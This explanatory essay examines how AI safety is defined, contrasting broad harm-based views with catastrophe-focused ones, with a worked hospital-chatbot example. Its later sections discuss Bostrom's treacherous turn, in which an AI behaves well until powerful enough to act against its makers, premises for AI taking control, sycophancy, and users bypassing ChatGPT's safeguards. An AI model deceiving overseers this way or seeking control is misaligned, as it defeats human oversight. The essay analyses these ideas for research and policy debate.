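# AI safety as the prevention of inadvertent and deliberate harm: the definition and its technical subfields

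## What the broad definition says

AI safety is research and practice that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A broad definition covers harm to people or the environment, whether inadvertent or deliberate. Inadvertent harm is harm that no one intended. It can result from a fault in the system, a human mistake, or behaviour that the system's makers did not want. Deliberate misuse occurs when someone uses a system intending harm or knowing that the use is harmful. Technical work is often divided into robustness, monitoring and capability control, alongside alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

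Both kinds of harm already happen. Some speech-to-text tools that doctors use to write up consultations have added imaginary treatments to patients' records, according to medical literature cited in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). As for deliberate harm, the research agenda *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a steep rise in the use of AI for cyberattacks and for making sexual images of people without their consent.

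### How developers make and release a model

Most of today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers train such a model on examples instead of writing rules for how it turns a question into an answer. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of training in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly with further examples (fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

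An AI system has a model at its core, to which developers add an interface, filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and perhaps access to the web. A company may keep the model's weights on its own computers and let customers use the system over the internet. Or it may release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) identifies two difficulties in vouching for such a system. One is the gap between what people want from it and the specification its developers work to. The other is that its inner workings are opaque, which makes it hard to trace a bad output to its cause.

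### Hazard, risk, accident and misuse

In an invented example, a hospital offers staff and patients a chatbot for questions about medicines. A nurse asks for the dose of a rare drug that hardly appears in the training data, and the chatbot replies fluently with a figure ten times too high. The same week, a man asks how to poison a relative without arousing suspicion, and the chatbot explains how.

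Safety engineering defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies that definition to the most advanced AI. The chatbot has at least two hazards. It tends to state wrong doses with confidence, and it can give usable instructions for a poisoning. Both hazards exist before anyone is hurt. An accident is an unplanned event that causes harm, so the nurse's question leads to an accident only if a patient receives the wrong dose and is harmed by it. If a pharmacist spots the error first, there was a hazard but no accident. The man with the relative is a case of deliberate misuse.

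One reason to begin with hazards rather than count failures, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), is that the link between individual failures and accidents is not obvious and may be hard to establish. Someone who checked the chatbot's answers only for errors would miss an accurate answer that helps the poisoner, yet would record a wrong answer about a drug that the hospital does not stock, which harms nobody.

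Risk adds likelihood and severity to the picture. Habli gives the technical formula as a product,

$$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood of harm} \times \text{severity of harm}.$$

Suppose nurses ask about the rare drug 100 times a year and the chatbot gets the dose wrong 20 times. A pharmacist catches 19 of those 20 errors, so one patient a year receives a wrong dose. If the hospital adds a second, independent check that stops nine in ten of the remaining errors, one patient receives a wrong dose every ten years. The risk has fallen tenfold, but the hazard is unchanged because the chatbot still gets the dose wrong as often as before.

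The formula is crude. It gives the same risk for one certain death as for a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, though few people would treat them alike. Nor can anyone honestly put a number on the poisoner's case, because nobody knows how many such people will turn up or how many of them would act on what they read. Habli sees risk as a social construct that depends on hard-to-quantify uncertainties, such as how people will actually use a tool.

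### Whose intention counts

Intent separates the two halves of the broad definition, though less cleanly than the example of the chatbot's two users suggests. Habli writes that system safety practitioners usually treat unintended harm as an accident or incident and malicious harm as a security event. But he points out that a surgeon intends to wound the patient, and the expected benefit to the patient may justify the wound. Misuse in the relevant sense therefore requires the intended harm to be wrong or unjustified.

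The word "misuse" also has a looser meaning that includes using a system wrongly without knowing it. François and colleagues count the harm this causes as unintentional, and compare a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can use as a weapon or hurt someone with through carelessness. If a patient asks the medicines chatbot about his chest pain, which it was never meant to handle, and stays at home on its advice, he has misused it, but any resulting harm is inadvertent. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) reports that the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls for designers to plan for such cases by anticipating "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the kind that arises from predictable human behaviour.

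Two other kinds of harm fit less neatly into the division between inadvertent and deliberate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misalignment from both accidents and misuse, on the view that a misaligned system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. Under the broad definition, such harm is inadvertent because no person intended it, whether or not the system did. The second kind is harm without any fault. Bengio, Clare and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are the effects of widespread use on society, such as disrupted labour markets or a loss of human autonomy. If the hospital's nurses come to rely on a chatbot that is nearly always right, and lose the habit of checking doses, there has been no misuse or malfunction. "Inadvertent" can be read broadly enough to include this, but there is no defect for an engineer to repair.

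### What counts as harm, and how much of it

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, borrows its definition of safety from an existing standard, in which a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Its account of risk has a longer list of who and what can be harmed: individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society and the environment.

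Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the range of harms covered by "safety" has grown. Safety assessments traditionally dealt with death, physical injury such as broken bones and burns, severe psychological injury, and damage to property. More recently, they came to recognise pollution and habitat destruction. In discussions of AI, "safety" now also covers systemic injustice, human extinction, and milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether this is progress. Any list of safety harms would include a patient's overdose, but only some would include a chatbot giving worse answers to patients who write poor English, and the phrase "harm to people" does not settle whether that case belongs.

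The word "prevent" also doesn't settle how much harm is too much. Taken literally, it means allowing no harm, which no chatbot that answers medical questions can promise. Safety engineers use a weaker standard. Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". According to *The Conscience Fallacy*, Guide 51 similarly refers to risk that is not tolerable, with the limit set by the current values of society. CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from a research centre at Northwestern University, lists other meanings of "safe" in use: the system causes no harm, does more good than harm, or does less harm than whatever it replaced.

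The same system can be safe under one of these readings and unsafe under another. The chatbot with one check behind it harms one patient a year, so it fails the test of no harm. It probably passes the test of more good than harm if it answers thousands of other questions well. If the printed handbook it replaced led to three wrong doses a year, it also passes the last test. For the poisoner, that test compares the chatbot's help with what he could have found elsewhere. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds beyond existing models and other technologies.

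So the sensible reading of "prevent" is "reduce to an acceptable level", but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. Habli insists that this is a social question and wants the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, to help answer it. Those people include the poisoner's relative, who has never used the chatbot.

### Three technical subfields, and alignment

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. The usual grouping of technical safeguards developed from research agendas of the late 2010s and early 2020s.

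Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended under unfamiliar conditions or attack. A robust chatbot would give the right dose of the rare drug or say that it has no reliable figure, and it would still refuse the poisoner after he presented his request as a scene for a novel.

Monitoring means observing a system's inputs, outputs, internal workings or use to detect harm or its warning signs. The hospital could send every low-confidence answer about a dose to a pharmacist and flag an account that asks about undetectable poisons six times in one evening.

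Capability control means limiting what a system is able or permitted to do, or who may use it, whatever its goals. For example, the developer could remove material on poisoning from the training data. The hospital could bar the chatbot from issuing prescriptions and restrict the dosing function to staff.

Alignment concerns how well a system matches somebody's intentions, and safety concerns whether harm results, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In their glossary, Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that the "somebody" may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters because a chatbot perfectly aligned with its user would help a user who wanted to poison someone. A badly misaligned model, meanwhile, may harm no one if it sits on an isolated computer with no users. Alignment is one route to safety, and an important one where a system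 acts with little supervision, but a hospital could not show that a system is safe just by showing that it is aligned with its users.

### How published definitions differ

Short definitions of AI safety sound alike but cover different cases. *What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers accidents, misuse and the loss of human control. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes research into the causes of unintended behaviour in machine learning systems and limits it to technical solutions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab comes closest to the broad definition, covering harm to individuals or the environment from both malfunction and misuse.

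All of these definitions cover a chatbot that gives the wrong dose. Three also cover the poisoner, but CSET's does so only if one argues that the developer never intended the chatbot to answer him. Teaching nurses to double-check the chatbot might save more patients than any change to the model, but CSET treats operator training as a worthwhile subject outside AI safety. Only the Rutgers definition mentions the environment.

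These differences have practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that the boundaries of a discipline shape what its researchers read, whom they work with and which of them politicians consult as experts. Governments also redraw these boundaries. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its new institute a remit that covered misuse, loss of control, biased outputs and psychological harm. In 2025, as *The Conscience Fallacy* recounts, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards national security and crime.

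The broad definition has four main alternatives. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to the field, including work on bias and privacy. Other researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks, especially from future systems. Some treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, with the same methods and idea of acceptable risk. Others limit safety to unintentional harm and assign malicious acts to security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) aims to clarify this distinction.

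## The view that AI safety covers every harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer the widest of these alternatives, which they call the Safety Conception. In their view, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. The harm can be of any size or kind, and the system that would cause it need not exist yet. The research can use any method, so a philosopher or someone drafting a licensing law can do AI safety as much as a programmer can. Research on the hospital chatbot's wrong doses qualifies, as does research on why it gives worse answers to patients with poor English or on how its developer treated the workers who prepared the training data.

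Harding and Kirk-Giannini count bias as a harm, so they want people who study it to publish in the same places and advise the same politicians as people who study bioterrorism.

### What researchers profess and what they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini admit that many AI safety researchers would probably accept their criterion, but they argue that these researchers don't follow it. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and the operative concept, which determines how they classify cases. For example, a hospital may define an emergency as any threat to life while its staff, without noticing, hurry only for patients who arrive by ambulance.

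Supporters of this view rely largely on quotations. Wikipedia's article, for example, defines AI safety as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", and adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, such as human extinction. Research on bias, misinformation and privacy fits that definition, yet people in the field often treat this research as marginal.

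Companies' own rules are better evidence than quotations. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) describes the frameworks that developers of the most advanced models publish, which set out the dangerous abilities that would oblige them to act. These frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most don't require action if a model puts Black users at a disadvantage in housing or employment, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discrimination.

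Silva and Oduro also had a language model classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the yearly total. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because the model had to put each paper in a single class, and its instructions defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and privacy loss. A paper on a discriminatory chatbot would normally be classed as ethics, even if its authors called it safety research.

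Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in the two fields. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. The fields overlap more than that figure suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers in the set had work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords.

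### Choosing a concept by what it does

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, rather than how people use the phrase. They want the concept to explain why the field's standard projects belong together, and they want its use to help reduce harm from AI.

A definition that explains the concept of AI safety has to stay close to existing practice, because one that strayed too far would describe a different concept. Some neglected topics may still turn out to have belonged to the field all along.

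The demand that the concept reduce harm is less usual. It comes from a tradition, common in feminist philosophy, of revising concepts such as gender to serve a practical goal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a definition affects people indirectly, by influencing which projects funders choose and which experts governments consult.

### Harm as the common thread

According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, work belongs to AI safety if it is trying to prevent harm from AI. On this view, a philosopher who asks whether almost any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power and an engineer who builds a detector for inputs that a system was never meant to handle can both be working on AI safety, though their methods have nothing in common.

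The two main rival definitions have trouble accounting for this. One defines AI safety as being about future catastrophes, which excludes much of the field's everyday technical work, since that work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. The engineer's detector, for example, may be just as useful for catching a garbled prescription. The other defines AI safety as a branch of engineering, which excludes the philosopher's work.

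Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that narrow definitions hide what different harms have in common. They claim that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what is in their pre-training text.

Bomb instructions and hate speech both draw on a language model's pre-training text, but so does nearly everything else the model writes, including sonnets, so this shared origin can't show that the two belong to one field. They also differ in ways that matter to an engineer. Bomb instructions depend on particular facts, which a developer might find and delete, whereas hate speech needs only ordinary words and an attitude found all over the internet.

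The argument for this view is stronger when it is about remedies. A developer can try to prevent both hate speech and bomb-making instructions by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, or screening its outputs. A researcher who read only about bomb-making instructions would miss what others had learned from years of failing to filter abuse.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This alignment failure could amplify bias or cause psychological harm without being catastrophic. A hospital chatbot that agrees with a nurse's wrong guess about a dose has the same fault. A definition of AI safety restricted to catastrophe would include some cases of sycophancy and exclude others.

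Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that no narrower concept could explain the field better, and that a wider one would admit research with nothing to unite it. They reach the first conclusion too quickly, inferring from two rivals that every other narrow definition would fail in the same way. A definition limited to death, injury and illness would still include both the philosopher and the engineer while excluding biased loan decisions. They could object that this definition breaks the continuity between bias and graver harms, but then their argument would depend mostly on their examples of that continuity.

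The test also requires some agreement about which projects are standard, and people give incompatible histories of the field. A founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute writes in *Alignment and Safety, Part One* that researchers worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015, hoping to make their concern more respectable by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* maintains that the phrase has always suggested AI escaping human control. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports the view of Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, that foundational work on AI safety always used a broad definition. Conceptual engineers needn't defer to history, but they do need a source for their list of standard projects.

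### Harm as the guide to priorities

To find out which concept of AI safety would reduce harm most, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and governments consult its members according to how much they know about preventing harm. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes. The third considers any harm but accepts only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to do best, because the others reject some useful projects and experts without considering their merits.

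The core of this argument is easy to put in symbols. Let $A$ contain every set of projects that the unrestricted community could pursue, and let $B$ contain the sets that a narrower rule permits. If $H(x)$ is the harm that a set $x$ prevents, then, because $B$ is part of $A$,

$$\max_{x \in A} H(x) \ge \max_{x \in B} H(x).$$

A wider choice of projects can't make the best option worse, but real funders don't reliably find the best option. Suppose a fund can pay for ten projects, and the best mix of work on rare disasters and everyday errors would save 100 lives. A committee free to choose anything might follow the newspapers, spend everything on everyday errors and save 60. A committee confined to rare disasters might save 70. The restriction would then have helped, because it kept the committee's bad judgement from diverting money away from a neglected problem.

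The comparison also leaves out everyone else who works on AI. If AI safety researchers ignored bias, researchers in AI ethics could still study it, perhaps better than a combined field would. The comparison should count the total harm that all these groups prevent, and they could prevent more by dividing the work than by merging.

However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) reasonably warn in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that when two communities work side by side without engaging each other, problems that lie between them can go unnoticed, and each may rediscover what the other already knows. Comparing imaginary communities cannot settle whether these problems are worse than those a merger would cause, because that is an empirical question.

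Harding and Kirk-Giannini have other arguments that depend less on ideal conditions. They point out that researchers can do and check technical work far more easily on systems that exist. If only future catastrophes count, work on today's models is AI safety only on the further premise that its lessons will carry over to later systems. Two teams could then run similar experiments, and only the team willing to mention future catastrophe would be doing AI safety. The people willing to mention it will mostly be those who already accept that view of the field, so the definition tends to exclude those who don't. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own criterion has a milder version of this problem, because it also depends on a project's aim. A team that makes a model more reliable in order to sell more copies is not doing AI safety by that criterion, though its results may prevent just as much harm.

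Harding and Kirk-Giannini also answer the worry that a wide field would neglect catastrophe. Work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority, but it would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it does not, and people who put catastrophe first disagree. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety ought to focus on harms happening now, especially to communities already marginalised. Under the Safety Conception, that work would also come first only if it prevented more harm than the alternatives.

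### What falls outside

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that plenty of research falls outside AI safety even if the field covers every harm from AI, because that research pursues something other than reducing harm. This is their reply to the worry that such a broad definition would be trivial because it would cover every moral question about AI.

The hospital chatbot illustrates their point. Who had the authority to put it on the wards, and whether patients should have had a say, are questions of legitimacy that arise even if the chatbot never makes a mistake. After an overdose, who owes the patient an apology or compensation is a question of justice for a harm that has already happened. If transparency is valuable for its own sake, a patient whom a computer has placed low on a waiting list may deserve an explanation even if it changes nothing. A team that uses AI to invent new forms of political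 representation is trying to promote human flourishing, which is a different goal from preventing harm.

A single project can belong to several fields, so an audit might serve both justice and safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude from AI safety much of the work that questions whether an outcome is harmful at all, or whether anyone can measure it. In their view, AI safety researchers mostly assume answers to those questions and study how to prevent the outcome.

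The reply shows that the definition isn't trivial, but its boundary is unclear because the criterion doesn't say what harm is. The definition comes closer to covering everything as a reader's idea of harm gets wider. For example, Harding and Kirk-Giannini put the private concentration of power inside AI safety and questions about power and legitimacy largely outside it. Anyone who thinks that living under unaccountable power is itself a harm will see no difference between the two.

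Fearnley and Habli cite Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition without endorsing or rejecting it, and describe the benefits and drawbacks of a broad concept of safety. One benefit is that developers have to state which harms they mean when they argue that a system is safe enough to use. But treating everything as a safety issue risks making the word "safety" "operationally meaningless". It may also obscure trade-offs between safety and other goals, because it counts those goals as part of safety.

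Both papers discuss "safetywashing", but they attribute it to opposite definitions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of its present products. Fearnley and Habli relay the concern that, once safety is confused with other good qualities, a company can present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Both tactics seem possible, which suggests that a definition alone offers little protection against a company determined to mislead.

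### One label for unlike disputes

Other critics object that a broad label groups together people who work on different problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects that need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, also called for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

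The political objection is more serious. In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. One attendee told Albergotti that a wide definition puts inherently political subjects, such as content moderation, alongside work against bioweapons, on which people of different parties might agree. Conservatives could then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Albergotti writes that advocates feared damage to the wider cause from incidents such as Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as Black. He compares the wide view to asking the US workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

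Later events give the attendee some support. *Alignment and Safety, Part One* describes how the Trump administration and technology interests used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. It adds that some people responded by rebranding their work as "AI security", with doubtful success.

In the same article by Albergotti, Nelson replies that the wide definition was already US policy and that the issues it covers have some support in both parties. Her examples are young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) likewise describes the White House's Blueprint as including discrimination and bias among the harms that safety addresses.

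The comparison with a workplace agency is also a weaker objection than it seems. An agency needs a limited remit because it has a fixed budget and legal powers, but a research field can be as broad as medicine, which covers both skin complaints and epidemics, with different specialists for each. Yudkowsky's separate names can label specialties within a broad field, as "dermatology" and "epidemiology" do in medicine.

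The political drawback remains, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't weigh it, although their own test requires them to. They said that a good concept should reduce harm, but the wide concept causes harm if calling biased images a safety problem makes a legislature less likely to pass rules on bioweapons. This problem doesn't arise in their ideal community, because governments there consult experts only for their knowledge.

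A narrow label also has political drawbacks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying safety to extinction may create resistance to safety measures among people who reject predictions of extinction. None of these writers measures either effect. Whether a label helps or hurts politically probably depends on the country and its government.

### How wide published research already is

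Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion to Harding and Kirk-Giannini by counting papers. They searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords included a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The work also had to mention some stage of a system's life, from design to removal. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and yielded 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing related work from 11 influential papers. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

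They sorted the papers by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that causes a system to make errors. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its decisions, and the third with badly specified systems. The smallest of the eight groups, undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), a summary for a general audience, reports that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy.

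This is good evidence that academic AI safety up to 2023 was mostly about making existing systems work properly, but weaker evidence about the proportions. The search word "robust" was bound to bring in a lot of engineering research. The review also left out online forums such as LessWrong and included only some preprints (papers posted before peer review), though much of the discussion of extinction takes place in those venues. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps in coverage.

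The review also does not support a view of AI safety quite as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Its search terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "privacy", so a paper on discrimination would appear only if it also used the vocabulary of safety. The review shows that the field covers much more than extinction, but the additional work is mainly engineering.

Kasirzadeh argues that this breadth makes for better government. Lawmakers can write rules against failures they can observe, without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming. People who disagree about the odds of extinction can still agree that a financial model should resist manipulation. She answers the objection that today's fixes won't work on a far more capable system by replying that aviation safety also began with simple inspections and improved over decades as people learned from failures. The aviation comparison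 is reasonable for harms that people survive and can investigate.

The later study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh does cover the social side. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 AI safety papers, collected up to July 2025. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers had methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning that ethics researchers didn't use. But both groups worked on the problems of opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

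They also shared an interest in distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Safety researchers mostly asked whether performance drops, and ethics researchers often asked whether the system stays fair. The hospital chatbot could perform worse and become unfair if it was trained on fluent English and then used by patients who don't write English fluently.

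Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two communities work together on such shared problems, but do not propose merging them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. In the case of the patient with poor English, it may be enough for the two teams to talk to each other.

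## The view that AI safety is about catastrophe

Some researchers think the purpose of AI safety is to prevent catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. They would treat a hospital chatbot that gives wrong doses as a lesser concern or someone else's responsibility. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who oppose this view, call it the Catastrophic Conception.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "catastrophic" for events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. It reserves "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

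In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a fatal hospital overdose is personal and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal.

### How strictly its supporters hold it

Ngo states the view most directly in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Ngo writes that the main concern behind technical work on AGI safety is that people might build autonomous agents far more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with theirs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read "AGI safety" here as another name for AI safety.

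Their other examples fit less well. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines safety research in machine learning as work to make the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini read "long-tail" as roughly "catastrophic", but a long tail is the range of rare cases far from the average, and these need not be catastrophic. In one of the paper's own examples, a stop sign is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, and a car that misreads it may kill somebody but won't end civilisation.

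Harding and Kirk-Giannini also quote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), on the danger that superhuman systems could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. But Dalrymple and colleagues define the safety problem as getting AI systems, "including (but not limited to)" those more intelligent than people, to avoid harmful or dangerous behaviour. They list disinformation, unfair decisions and invasions of privacy among the more immediate risks, and think these pose similar technical challenges to the catastrophic ones.

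Few people who hold this view would therefore exclude everyday harms from the field. Even Ngo wants people to reduce other harms from AI if his main argument turns out to be wrong. The view is more defensible as a claim that the worst outcomes should take priority, whatever else AI safety includes.

### Scale, irreversibility and neglect

The first argument for that priority is scale, since an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, while a wrong dose kills one patient. To show how little time there might be to respond, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside note that one in four Americans and one in two Europeans caught the omicron variant of COVID-19 within 100 days of its detection. Bostrom would also count the people who could have lived in later generations, though how much they add depends on how far one discounts future benefits.

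An existential catastrophe also allows no second attempt. Bostrom argues that societies learned to cope with epidemics, wars and industrial accidents by trial and error, which is useless against an event from which nobody recovers. The comparison with aviation fails in this respect, because engineers could learn from each crash. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues give a further reason to start early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense, according to which about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The internet's designers, for example, built an academic network without security in mind, and engineers have spent decades patching it.

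This is a good reason to prepare, but people can still learn from lesser events. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe one from 2022, when researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

Bostrom argues that existential risk is neglected partly because reducing it is a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues find a similar problem inside companies, which have reasons to make a system fairly reliable but few reasons to prepare it for events outside anyone's experience. Competition adds to the problem, and they blame it for Boeing's unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

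The argument that catastrophic risks are neglected is weaker now than it was in 2002. Silva and Oduro found that the safety rules leading AI developers publish already concentrate on the most severe risks. At these companies, harm to patients who write poor English might be more neglected.

### Why powerful systems might fail differently

Much of the argument for putting catastrophe first depends on the claim that powerful systems would fail in ways that weak ones do not. If they failed in the same ways, fixing the faults in today's systems would be good preparation for more powerful ones.

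Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the claim with a story. Driverless trucks crash and military drones hit civilians, so engineers make the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they release it, with disastrous results. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and calls this the treacherous turn.

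The system in the story might have cooperated only while it was too weak to do anything else. But the turn doesn't have to be planned in advance. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. It may know that the sponsor would object. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, includes the premise that an agent's intelligence does little to determine its final goals. This premise, called the orthogonality thesis, implies that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make a system kinder.

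Ngo breaks his own version, the "second species" argument, into four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. The systems will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is surest of the first premise and least sure of the second. He accepts that his reasoning about goals may treat machines too much like people, but doubts that anyone can predict the behaviour of a generally intelligent system without doing so to some extent. Dalrymple and colleagues defend the third premise by arguing that it is hard to specify exactly the goal one means, and that a system may fail to adopt even a well-specified goal. Researchers have seen small versions of both problems in existing systems.

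The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that belief in a treacherous turn severely limits what we can learn from evidence. He compares it to sceptical theism, the view that humans cannot tell whether God has good reasons for permitting evil. A believer who holds this view can no longer treat any amount of suffering as evidence against God. Similarly, if a dangerous AI would behave just as well as a safe one, its makers can learn nothing about its safety from its good behaviour, and it is hard to see what could ever reassure them.

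The objection works best against someone who says that no evidence could count, and less well against the more modest claim that ordinary behavioural tests are weak evidence about a system that can recognise them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue similarly that every test relies on its inputs resembling those the system will meet in use. They also note that testers examined ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its public release. Possible remedies are to limit how capable systems may become and to look for evidence inside the model.

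Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat the difficulty of testing future systems as a reason not to define AI safety by those systems. Yet some experiments on existing systems do address future ones directly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one method, "sandwiching", which tests ways of supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor. In the hospital, a clerk with no medical training might try to get sound advice on doses from the chatbot, and a pharmacist would then grade the result. The model's knowledge lies between the clerk's and the pharmacist's. If the clerk succeeds, the same technique might help people supervise a model that no pharmacist could check, although the experiment can't prove that it would.

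### What the arithmetic settles

Scale has such influence on this debate because of a simple calculation. Suppose that advanced AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that everyday AI failures are certain to kill 10,000. Both figures are invented. The expected number of deaths from the catastrophe is its probability multiplied by its death toll:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000{,}000.$$

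That is 800 times the certain loss. The two are equal when the probability $p$ of catastrophe is

$$p = \frac{10{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{800{,}000}.$$

So it isn't enough for a sceptic to say that catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who gave each of Ngo's four premises only a 1 in 10 chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four together a 1 in 10,000 chance. That still comes to 800,000 expected deaths. To reach the break-even point, the sceptic would have to give each premise about a 1 in 30 chance.

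The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If everyday failures killed 10,000 people every year for a century, the total would be a million, and the break-even point would rise to 1 in 8,000. If the catastrophe also prevented 72 billion future lives, and those counted as much as present ones, the original break-even point would fall to 1 in 8 million.

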